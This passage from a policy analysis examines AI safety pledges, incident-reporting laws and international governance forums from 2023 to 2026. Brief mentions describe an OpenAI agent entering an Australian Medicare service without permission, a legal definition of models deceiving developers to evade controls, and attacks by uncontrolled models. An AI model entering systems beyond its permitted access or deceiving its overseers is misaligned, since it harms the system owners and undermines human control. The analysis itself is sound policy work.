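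These grades depend heavily on who awards them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. The reviewers could also weight the indicators as they liked, and their individual grades are confidential, so readers cannot see how much they disagreed. Mistral objected that the index penalises open models, whose users can add the safeguards they need. This may be fair for some indicators, but it does not explain why Mistral failed to publish a document it had promised.

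Both studies rank Anthropic and OpenAI highest. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent studies would give, because the institute took its indicators for safety frameworks, and some of its evidence, from SaferAI.

### What companies report under the Hiroshima code

The Seoul commitments let every company design its own document. The OECD's reporting framework for the Hiroshima code instead gives all companies the same questions. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, describe its first version, which had 39 questions in seven sections:

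- how the organisation identifies and tests for risks
- how it manages those risks and protects its systems
- what it publishes about its models' abilities and limits
- who is responsible internally, and how it handles incidents
- how it tells people that content comes from AI
- what research on safety it carries out or funds
- how it tries to make AI benefit society

Twenty-four organisations had reported by late November 2025. Nine were Japanese and seven American, and none came from Britain, France or Italy, although all three belong to the G7. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part. Chinese companies cannot take part, because participants must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD Recommendation.

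The OECD (2025) announced that leading developers were taking "significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. Its analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks*, covers 20 of the reports and found that many organisations use increasingly sophisticated methods, including adversarial testing and AI tools that help explain how a model behaves. But companies wrote these reports about themselves and submitted them voluntarily, and those with poor practices had strong reasons not to take part.

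The reports are also hard to compare. Bogen and colleagues found that they ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, one concentrated on a specific model, and ten mixed the two. A customer who wants to know which of two developers tests more thoroughly might be comparing one's general policy with the other's results for a single product. When researchers at the University of Tokyo proposed ranking or scoring the reports, participants objected.

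According to *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff verify only that the organisation is eligible, that it answered every question and that the links work. They do not check whether the answers are true. If a developer wrote that independent experts test each of its models before release, the OECD would check that the link to the experts' website opens, but would not ask the experts whether they had access to the models.

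The organisation itself attests that its answers are accurate. The OECD may remove it from its public list if the answers prove false or the organisation acts against them. The OECD says that being listed does not certify compliance with the code.

In May 2026 the OECD launched a second version with a simpler structure and separate questions for companies that develop models, build applications or only use AI (OECD, 2026). More than 50 organisations pledged to report, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Reports that arrived by 1 September 2026 will be used in the next analysis, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

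The higher number overstates developers' participation because it includes pledges from a preparatory school, the Paris transport operator RATP and the online clothing retailer Zalando. These organisations may learn something useful from taking part, but the G7 wrote the code for organisations that develop advanced AI. A report from Meta or xAI would reveal more about the risks the code addresses than dozens of reports from companies that use other people's models, but neither had submitted one by June 2026.

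### Was Google late with safety information?

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a report on its safety tests and published a first, short one about three weeks later. In August, TIME reported on a letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises. They feared that releasing a powerful model without details of its safety tests would set a dangerous precedent. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier development, organised the letter.

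Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models go through rigorous safety checks, including checks by the British institute. It had called the March version experimental and intended to publish fuller documentation when the model became generally available.

The wording of the commitments gives Google a reasonable defence. Companies promised to assess a model's risks before deployment and to report publicly on its capabilities and limitations, but they set no deadline for the report. Google could therefore have done the tests on time and published the results later without clearly breaking its promise.

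The critics have the better argument about the purpose of the report. People could already use the model in March, and calling it "experimental" did not make it less capable. If it had been dangerous, a report three weeks later would have come too late for anyone outside Google to warn about it before the release. The commitments should have required publication on or before the day of release, and the governments that negotiated them could have asked for this.

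xAI has a weaker defence in a similar case. Stelling and colleagues report that it released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card (a document that describes a model and its test results), although it had promised in its framework to share such results. A draft of the framework had also contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and in August xAI published a final version without them.

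### Anthropic and the promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, before the Bletchley summit. In it, the company promised to pause development if a model became too dangerous for the safeguards available. In February 2026 it released version 3.0, which dropped that promise. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

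Anthropic mainly argued that a pause by one company may not make anyone safer. If the most careful developer stops while its rivals continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the company that stopped loses its ability to do safety research on the best models. The new policy also contains promises, including regular reports on risk. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework and commitments to third-party audits.

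The institute's reviewers nevertheless want Anthropic to reverse the change. They found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own, and accused the industry of changing the standards it had set for itself. They worry that a promise to stop matters only when stopping would hurt the company, which is when it has the most reason to abandon the promise.

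In its Seoul commitments, Anthropic promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds, with no exception for competition. But it also reserved the right to change its approach if it explained why. It later changed its approach and explained why, so the revision probably complies with the text while removing much of the point of the original promise.

Anthropic's reasoning is more persuasive for a single company than for the whole industry. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model, a second one adds less danger than the first, though it still gives criminals another system to try. But if every developer makes its caution depend on what the others do, each can cite a competitor as a reason to continue. Stelling and colleagues had warned in 2025 that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

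In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that each proposal depends on several well-funded companies stopping at the same time, in countries including the United States and China, under terms that all of them can verify. No company offered to slow or pause before the others. Governments are better placed than companies to arrange such terms, but they never produced the joint thresholds that could have triggered a pause.

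METR's *Published company policies* shows how quickly these documents change. Anthropic's policy was at version 3.3 by May 2026, and the company has since published version 3.4. Frequent revision can improve a policy, but anyone who wants to hold the company to it has to check which version applied at the time.

### Which promises have become legal duties?

When the companies made their commitments in Seoul, Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said regulation would need to accompany them. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, expected them to lay the foundation for national laws. The European Union and several American states have since made some of these commitments legal requirements.

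The EU's AI Act creates obligations for developers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that pose systemic risks. A code of practice explains how developers can meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that declines to sign, as Meta did, must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

Developers that sign the safety chapter must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. They also describe how they intend each model to behave, including which principles it should follow and which requests it should refuse. If a serious incident occurs, they report it within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity. They then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

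This could particularly affect Mistral, which ignored the Seoul deadline but signed the European code. It may therefore have to give regulators the kind of document it never published, though the public might still not see it.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks and to cover models they use only internally. The ministers in Seoul had left such models out of their statement. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what counts as a violation.

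That uncertainty could encourage companies to promise less. Prosecutors can check whether a developer has kept a commitment like "we will not release a model that completes this test" much more easily than one like "we may consider delaying release." The law makes existing promises more reliable but lets companies decide how much to promise.

California and New York have also set deadlines for reporting "critical safety incidents". A developer has 15 days in California and 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Future of Life Institute also lists an Illinois law, SB 315.

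These deadlines improve on voluntary reporting. In the institute's survey, OpenAI stated that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of an incident. But Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The forum announced in February 2026 that members had shared such information, but did not say who had shared what.

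But the state laws define incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls counts if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The OpenAI agent that entered an Australian Medicare service in June 2026 was looking for statistics and, as far as is known, injured nobody. OpenAI would probably not have had to report it under either definition, and a report would have gone to American officials rather than Australian ones.

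The Seoul commitments deserve some credit for these laws, because they made it normal for frontier developers to have a safety framework. Legislators could then require companies to publish and follow frameworks that many had already written. But Anthropic and OpenAI had adopted frameworks in 2023, before the Seoul summit, so lawmakers might have copied the idea anyway.

### Have governments responded to broken promises?

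Four developers agreed around the Bletchley summit to let the British institute test models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had yet to provide access. Computer Weekly, in *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, asked the British technology ministry whether voluntary promises were enough given this, and when it would push for mandatory ones. The ministry answered that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

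No government appears to have publicly declared any company in breach of the Seoul commitments since then, not even the six that had not published a framework, which takes no technical judgement to check. The British government last updated its page on the commitments three days before the Paris summit, so the page lists the companies that made them but doesn't record which ones followed through. Two non-profits, METR and SaferAI, tracked that instead.

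Governments have some defensible reasons for this silence. The commitments were voluntary, and a government that publicly criticised a company might discourage others from joining the next agreement. The British institute also depends on developers for access to their models. But the same reasons would apply to almost any breach, so a company that knows this has little to fear from missing a deadline.

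The American government has acted quickly on other grounds. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release, under an export-control directive that cited national security. Because the order relied on export controls, other developers could not tell from it whether the government would ever hold them to their own thresholds.

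## Do the summit, United Nations and Chinese-led statements form one consensus?

Most of the recent statements on AI share the same broad aims, because largely the same governments support them. Nearly all of these governments want AI to serve development, remain under human control and be shared with poorer countries. They disagree much more about who should organise international cooperation, how freely the technology should cross borders, and whether outsiders may judge what a state does with it. The United States now opposes global governance of AI through the United Nations. China calls the UN the main channel for such governance, but in July 2026 it launched an AI organisation outside the UN.

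### Two UN resolutions and a compact

The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI within four months in 2024. The United States led negotiations on the first, resolution 78/265 of March, which spread the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy". China led negotiations on the second, resolution 78/311 of July, which deals with capacity-building, or help for countries that lack the skills, data and computing power to develop and use AI. Each country supported the other's text, and both resolutions passed by consensus.

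The American and Chinese resolutions overlap a good deal. Both encourage help for developing countries and refer to safe, secure and trustworthy systems. The clearest difference is on trade, where the Chinese text calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. The passage names no country, but China considers American limits on the sale of advanced chips discriminatory. The United States presents those limits as a matter of national security, so it could accept the wording.

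In September 2024 the Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a broader agreement on digital technology in which governments promised to create a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Resolution 79/325 established both in August 2025. According to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, the Dialogue's task is "to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned". It also has to help close digital divides between and within countries. The Dialogue has no decisions to make under its mandate, which probably explains why every government could accept it.

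The UN presents the Dialogue as an addition to other forums. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, published by the American think tank CSIS, reports that Secretary-General António Guterres said it would "complement existing efforts around the world" and cited the work of the OECD and the G7. In his view, the UN could add a seat for every country. This is a real difference, since most countries have never belonged to either the OECD or the G7.

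### What came out of Geneva

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) reports more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants. By either count, nearly twice as many countries took part as endorsed the New Delhi declaration.

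The outcome document is a summary by the two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. It records the main discussions and what they saw as emerging agreement, but no government endorsed it. According to CADE, the recurring themes were skills and infrastructure, the gap between countries, human rights, the protection of children, and cooperation that includes groups outside government. These themes could have come from almost any of the earlier texts.

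Some news coverage made the result sound more definite. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) describes the Dialogue itself as calling for a new global system, although a meeting without a negotiated text cannot call for anything on its members' behalf. The Chinese version, Wang and Chen's *国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (2026), adds a passage in which Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the UN's scientific panel, says that developing countries lack the means to assess and audit AI, and that China is helping them through the UN.

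To prepare for the Geneva meeting, the organisers consulted governments, companies, researchers and civil society from January 2026, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. IT-Online reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first; most other groups put safety first.

The finding is limited because the submissions came only from those who chose to write, and a government that ranks capacity-building first may still care about safety. But it helps to explain why the AI summits moved from the dangers discussed at Bletchley towards access and development. Many governments wanted that change, whatever the hosts in Paris and New Delhi preferred. The finding also suggests that governments' priorities differed from those of the researchers and campaigners who follow the subject.

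Capacity-building is expensive, however, and the UN has not secured the money. In *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked governments to carry out their existing promises, with financing and measurable progress. Safety researchers make in effect the same complaint about the summits, but about a different promise.

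### China's texts and its new organisation

China published its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. The initiative asked states to respect one another's sovereignty and not to use AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs. It opposed "exclusive groups" that keep others from developing AI, and supported discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. It also called for several safety measures, including testing systems according to their level of risk and keeping AI under human control.

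The next major text came at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AI "an international public good that benefits mankind". A public good here means something everybody should be able to use, so the phrase supports China's case against restricting exports. The plan also backs the Global Digital Compact and the two UN bodies promised in the compact, which the General Assembly created a month later.

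Earlier that month, the leaders of BRICS had issued a statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro. BRICS is a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates. Its leaders wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance, and stressed national sovereignty, development and open-source AI (systems that others can download and adapt). The statement matters because India and Brazil accepted it alongside China, and both are democracies with their own reasons to distrust rules made by rich countries.

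The most recent text is Beijing Review's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference* (2026), issued in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. It criticises an "uneven distribution of resources and unfair distribution of power" and calls for countries of the Global South to benefit equally from AI. Its practical points concern innovation, the use of AI across industry, open-source software and data. Representatives of more than 100 countries and international organisations attended, but a chair's statement is the host's own text, so their attendance does not mean they endorsed it.

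China took a more lasting step on the eve of the conference, when 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Caixin Global (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body outside the UN system and names Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon among the founders. WAICO will be based in China. Guterres's attendance at the signing lent the organisation some of the UN's prestige but gave the UN no control over it.

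China's founding of WAICO is in tension with its insistence on the UN as the main channel. China can fairly answer that the G7, the OECD and the network of AI safety institutes are also outside the UN, and that most developing countries have no place in them. But China can then no longer claim that it alone respects the UN's central role.

### Common ground and its limits

The Chinese-led and summit texts are more alike than their sponsors' rivalry would suggest. The preamble of the New Delhi declaration, reprinted by The Free Press Journal (2026), states that AI's promise is best realised "only when its benefits are shared by humanity", and the Shanghai statement similarly refers to "ensuring AI truly benefits all humanity". The first of the New Delhi declaration's seven pillars, "democratizing AI resources", is close to the Shanghai statement's criticism of uneven distribution.

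The Chinese text is arguably stronger than the New Delhi declaration on severe risk. According to MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026), the chair wanted countries to strengthen safeguards for frontier models. The New Delhi declaration contains no such request. Translation makes the comparison less certain because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Where an English version has "development and security", the original may cover accidents and loss of control as well as attacks.

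The texts also refer to one another. In the Paris statement, governments acknowledged the UN's resolutions in the plural, so they did not have to choose between the American and the Chinese one. The copy of the statement on Digital Watch also lists the 2025 World AI Conference among the next "milestones" for following up the summit's commitments. European governments thus pointed to a conference in Shanghai, where China presented its own action plan five months later.

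The statements agree less about sovereignty. At Bletchley, governments accepted that their approaches might differ with national circumstances, which leaves each a good deal of freedom. China's initiative goes further by treating outside judgement of a state's choices as interference. If a government ordered a foreign company's chatbot to refuse questions about a banned opposition party, the Chinese reading would require the company to follow local law, while the order itself would be objectionable under the Paris statement's "human rights based" approach.

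Lingua Sinica similarly interprets China's use of terms such as "fairness and inclusiveness" and "multilateralism" as a way to promote state-centred regulation over norms based on individual rights. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, used both terms at a meeting where he presented the 2023 initiative as the foundation for a group of states on AI capacity-building. The group's members may understand the terms more simply. Zambia's representative told the same meeting that he expected the group to narrow the AI divide and support the UN's role.

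The United States and China disagree most sharply over access to technology. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out that advanced chips and AI capabilities are concentrated mainly in these two countries, so both could do more to share them. The United States restricts the sale of its best chips to China, and in 2026 it offered other countries American technology instead of common rules. China favours open-source models and opposes export controls. But the Shanghai statement encourages open source "in a responsible manner" and respects "the independent choices of enterprises", so a Chinese company can still keep its best model closed.

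### Who stands behind which text

The table shows the positions of five major participants. The EU is not a member of the UN, so its entries for General Assembly texts refer to its 27 member states.

| Text | United States | China | EU | United Kingdom | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| UN resolution 78/265, March 2024 | Led; consensus | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus |
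| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | Endorsed | No | Endorsed | Endorsed | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Endorsed | No | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| UN resolution 78/311, July 2024 | Consensus | Led; consensus | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | No vote | No vote | No vote | No vote | No vote |
| Paris Statement, February 2025 | Refused | Endorsed | Endorsed | Refused | Endorsed |
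| BRICS statement on AI, July 2025 | Not a member | Endorsed | Not a member | Not a member | Endorsed |
| UN resolution 79/325, August 2025 | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| G20 Carolina Principles, September 2026 | Led; endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |

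India and the EU have endorsed the widest range of statements. India is the only one of the five to have endorsed both the detailed Seoul paragraphs on severe risk and the BRICS text on sovereignty and development. The only summit declarations that both the United States and China have endorsed are Bletchley and New Delhi.

Adoption by consensus is weaker evidence of a country's support than endorsement. The United States, for instance, let resolution 79/325 pass by consensus but later voted against appointing the Panel's members. A country's absence from a list of endorsers can also have several explanations. Only the EU and the ten countries at the leaders' session endorsed the Seoul Declaration, so a country may be missing because it was not at that session.

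### Why two governments refused in Paris

The American refusal in Paris followed a change of government. J. D. Vance, the new vice-president, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. He objected to foreign governments tightening their rules on American companies, and warned against partnerships with authoritarian states on AI. The Paris statement imposed no regulation, but it reaffirmed the promise to set up the UN's panel and dialogue, and China endorsed it.

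Britain gave a different reason. A government spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. When journalists asked whether Britain was following the United States, the prime minister's office said it was not aware of the American reasons. Britain did join initiatives on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

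The two objections conflict, because the United States disliked the idea of international governance while Britain wanted more clarity about it. The New Delhi declaration met the American objection because its measures are voluntary and it does not mention the UN's bodies. Britain endorsed it too, although it is even less clear about governance. The most plausible explanation is that refusing a broad, mild text alongside the United States had few consequences for Britain in 2025, whereas refusing one alone in 2026 would have been conspicuous.

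Washington has become more firmly opposed to UN control of AI since the Paris summit. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI. That same week President Trump suggested that the UN might play a constructive role in an AI system for verifying the ban on biological weapons. So the administration can imagine the UN helping with a task that Washington has chosen, but objects to the UN choosing the tasks itself.

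Trump repeated the objection in November 2026 at the Shenzhen summit of APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific economies. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports that he rejected any global regulation that could control or restrain AI and promised the United States would not allow it. He also conceded that AI had some bad elements and needed careful handling. At the same summit, Xi Jinping urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

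### The G7, the G20 and APEC in 2026

The older economic forums also took up AI in 2026, and the host shaped each result. France chaired the G7 meeting in Evian in June. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), the leaders addressed child safety, compatible rules across borders, and sharing information about incidents. These subjects continue the G7's 2023 Hiroshima work, on a smaller scale.

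The United States chaired the G20 and used it to promote its own approach. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that, before the ministers met, a White House official said Washington would press members not to establish new bodies to oversee AI. On 2 September, in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, the ministers unanimously adopted a statement that includes the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies. *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* (Eastland) reports that China and Russia agreed, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said getting everyone on board had taken an "enormous amount of work".

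Under the non-binding principles, governments should regulate AI sector by sector, avoid creating new regulators, work closely with companies when vetting new technology, and consider the downsides of delay. For example, a medicines agency would assess an AI system that analyses X-rays, because it already assesses medical equipment.

Sectoral regulation works less well for a general-purpose model, which may both write software and answer medical questions. The ministers made some allowance for such models. MeriTalk's *G20 Members Back Light-Touch Approach to AI Regulation* quotes the principle that existing sectoral approaches should apply "where appropriate", with new regulation for matters that they cannot address. The EU can cite that exception to defend its rules for general-purpose models. A request to avoid new regulators does not affect the EU's AI Office either, because the office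 already exists.

The European Commission's Henna Virkkunen supported innovation at the meeting but warned about a recent wave of attacks by uncontrolled models and wanted close international coordination in response. InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also saw a need for international standards and oversight. Both companies asked for more than the governments had agreed, even though the principles would regulate their products lightly.

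China supports both the G20 statement and WAICO, which it had launched less than seven weeks earlier, although the Washington Examiner opinion article *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) presented the statement as the American answer to WAICO. China could support the Carolina Principles without contradiction because WAICO is a body for cooperation and does not regulate anyone. The principles also suit a government that does not want foreign regulators judging its companies.

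The G20's leaders are due to formally adopt the principles in Florida on 14 and 15 December 2026, and probably will, though the group is badly divided on other matters. The Rio Times' *G20 Heads to Miami Without a Consensus* reports that the group's foreign ministers could not agree on a joint text in late October, and the United States issued a chair's statement instead.

In July, while China chaired APEC, the APEC (2026) forum on AI in Chengdu issued a statement on developing AI in the region, under the theme "Promoting AI Development for Good and for All". The Shanghai chair's statement had used almost the same phrase a week earlier. China had brought its wording into a forum that includes the United States, much as the United States had brought "safe, secure and trustworthy" into the General Assembly.

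It had less success with the leaders. Observers had expected China to make AI regulation a major theme of the November summit, but the leaders' Shenzhen Outlook only commends APEC's efforts to advance discussions, such as its AI initiative, according to ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026). The initiative runs from 2026 to 2030. Профиль's *Декларация саммита АТЭС не упоминает украинский конфликт и ситуацию вокруг Ирана* (2026) reports that the leaders also endorsed a separate statement on AI and employment, and asked members to take account of data leaks, online fraud and illegal uses of AI.

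### The American-Chinese dialogue

Although the United States and China disagreed about global rules, during Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 they announced a direct dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two official versions of the announcement side by side. The White House called the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", but the rest of the wording is nearly identical.

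The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording and that all parties could discuss the question further. Each side could therefore tell its public that it had kept its own name for the technology.

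The incident channel is the most practical part of the agreement but the least developed. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, because neither can warn the other about incidents it doesn't know of. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and assign technical staff to the task. He thought a likely trigger was an AI agent that enters computer systems in the other country without permission.

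Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack by an AI system that shuts down a hospital. The agent that broke into an Australian health service in June 2026 would have met Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. Under a threshold based on harm, governments would hear little about the minor incidents that might warn them of a major one.

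On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Such an exchange would partly make up for the lack of a Chinese member in the network of AI safety institutes. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent also warned against illusions about the countries' differences. A week later neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

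Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). This would extend an understanding from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

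The agreement would also cover military AI, which the other tracks leave out. The Paris statement and those of the earlier summits apply only to civil uses of AI, as do the General Assembly's two resolutions of 2024. But the evidence for the agreement is mainly Bessent's account in a television interview, which AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reported. According to Xinhua, Xi said more generally that the two countries should keep AI under human control. Without a published text, it is unclear what counts as a "major" action, or whether a person who approves a computer's list of targets in a few seconds has taken part in the decision.

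In its summary of the meeting, the Chinese government promised more cooperation on AI but announced no breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Washington had tightened its AI chip restrictions days earlier. It is unclear whether the officials' dialogue due in November has taken place. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the present relationship allows, according to VOA's report on a Council on Foreign Relations panel. He added that talking could still help each side understand the risks and build some confidence, which was roughly the purpose of the first arms control talks.

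### Do overlapping forums help or get in the way?

Before most of these forums existed, Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp compared a single international body with many separate ones in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). A single body can coordinate policy, saves small countries the cost of attending several, and makes it harder for states to choose the forum with the weakest requirements. But it can be slow to create and adapt, and if its founders design it badly, all its members have to live with the result.

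The drawbacks of having many forums became clear in July 2026. The UN Dialogue met in Geneva on the 6th and 7th, the World AI Conference opened in Shanghai on the 17th, and APEC's forum met in Chengdu on the 24th. A rich country can send separate teams, but a small ministry with two or three people who understand AI has to choose, and its staff may spend the month travelling between meetings that produce similar statements. In 2027, the second UN Dialogue, in New York, comes only a month before the next AI summit, in Geneva.

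Having many forums also lets governments choose the answer they like. Indonesia, for example, endorsed the Seoul ministers' statement on severe risk and the Paris statement, accepted the BRICS text on sovereignty, helped found WAICO and supports the Carolina Principles. It could cite one of these texts to defend either a strict safety rule or a decision to have none. None of the texts ranks above the others, so nobody can say Indonesia has chosen the wrong one.

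Those who see the forums as complementary argue that different problems need different groups. Brookings (2026) holds that reducing the risks will take overlapping efforts by the two powers, multilateral institutions, governments, industry and researchers. An alert about a dangerous system has to pass quickly between a few people who trust the channel, and 193 countries cannot negotiate one at short notice. But countries without computing power need to take part in discussions about how to help them. The UN seems aware of the difficulty, since the programme for its Geneva meeting, *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, set aside the last working session for a "Dialogue of Dialogues" on how the various efforts fit together.

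The separate forums have also kept the United States and China in contact when a single forum might have failed. If AI governance had depended on the UN alone, American opposition would have stopped most of it in 2026. Instead, the two countries supported the same texts in New Delhi and Chapel Hill and set up a direct channel between themselves.

The argument that the forums complement one another is strongest where they divide the work, but so far they mostly have not. Nearly all produce general statements about benefits, skills and trust. Dividing the work would matter most for incidents. The G7 leaders want to share information about them, and the United States and China plan a separate channel, but there is no common definition of an incident and no agreed way to pass a warning from one group to the other. If an American company's agent disabled a hospital network in Kenya, neither arrangement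 would oblige anyone to tell the Kenyan government.

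## How far have the principles reached national policy and law?

An international text on AI affects people only when a ministry, a regulator or a parliament acts on it. The OECD and UNESCO keep records of what governments do, and researchers at the University of Toronto score G7 and G20 members on selected promises. The records are long and most of the scores are high, but neither shows whether a government acted because of the text. Laws give better evidence, since legislators sometimes copy the wording, as they did when they used the OECD's definition of an AI system in the EU's AI Act and in American law. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI, which would bind the states that ratify it, is still not in force.

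### What the OECD and UNESCO record

The OECD collects AI policies from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations in an online database, the Policy Navigator. For example, a national contact point added *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026) on 28 May 2026, and an OECD analyst updated the entry on 6 July. The report assesses Cambodia's policies and how prepared the country is for AI, and the database lists it as one of the country's initiatives.

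An official drafting a law can use the database to see what other countries have tried. But the database is a poor measure of implementation, because an unfunded strategy and a law with a regulator to enforce it each count as one entry. A country may also have a long list simply because its contact point is diligent about reporting.

The OECD's 2024 review of the Recommendation covered how countries were implementing it, but it mainly led to a revision of the text. The OECD does not grade countries on the AI principles, so governments have not had to justify poor ratings.

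UNESCO has a more structured tool, the Readiness Assessment Methodology. According to UNESCO, member states asked for it so that they could measure how ready they were at a given time. Assessors gather information on a country's laws, society, economy, research and education, and technical infrastructure, and then recommend next steps for the government.

UNESCO was working with more than fifty countries when it published its report on Chile, but not all of them had finished their assessments. Reports on India, El Salvador and Cambodia have followed. India's technology ministry and UNESCO launched the India report together at the New Delhi summit, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). El Salvador's government worked on its assessment through its national AI agency and is using it for a national roadmap, according to Digital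 Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador*.

A country can be ready to apply UNESCO's Recommendation without complying with it. It could have a data protection law, good engineers and a national AI strategy while its police used facial recognition for the kind of mass surveillance that the Recommendation rejects. UNESCO also carries out the assessment with the government being assessed, which probably makes the government more willing to use the advice and UNESCO less willing to embarrass it.

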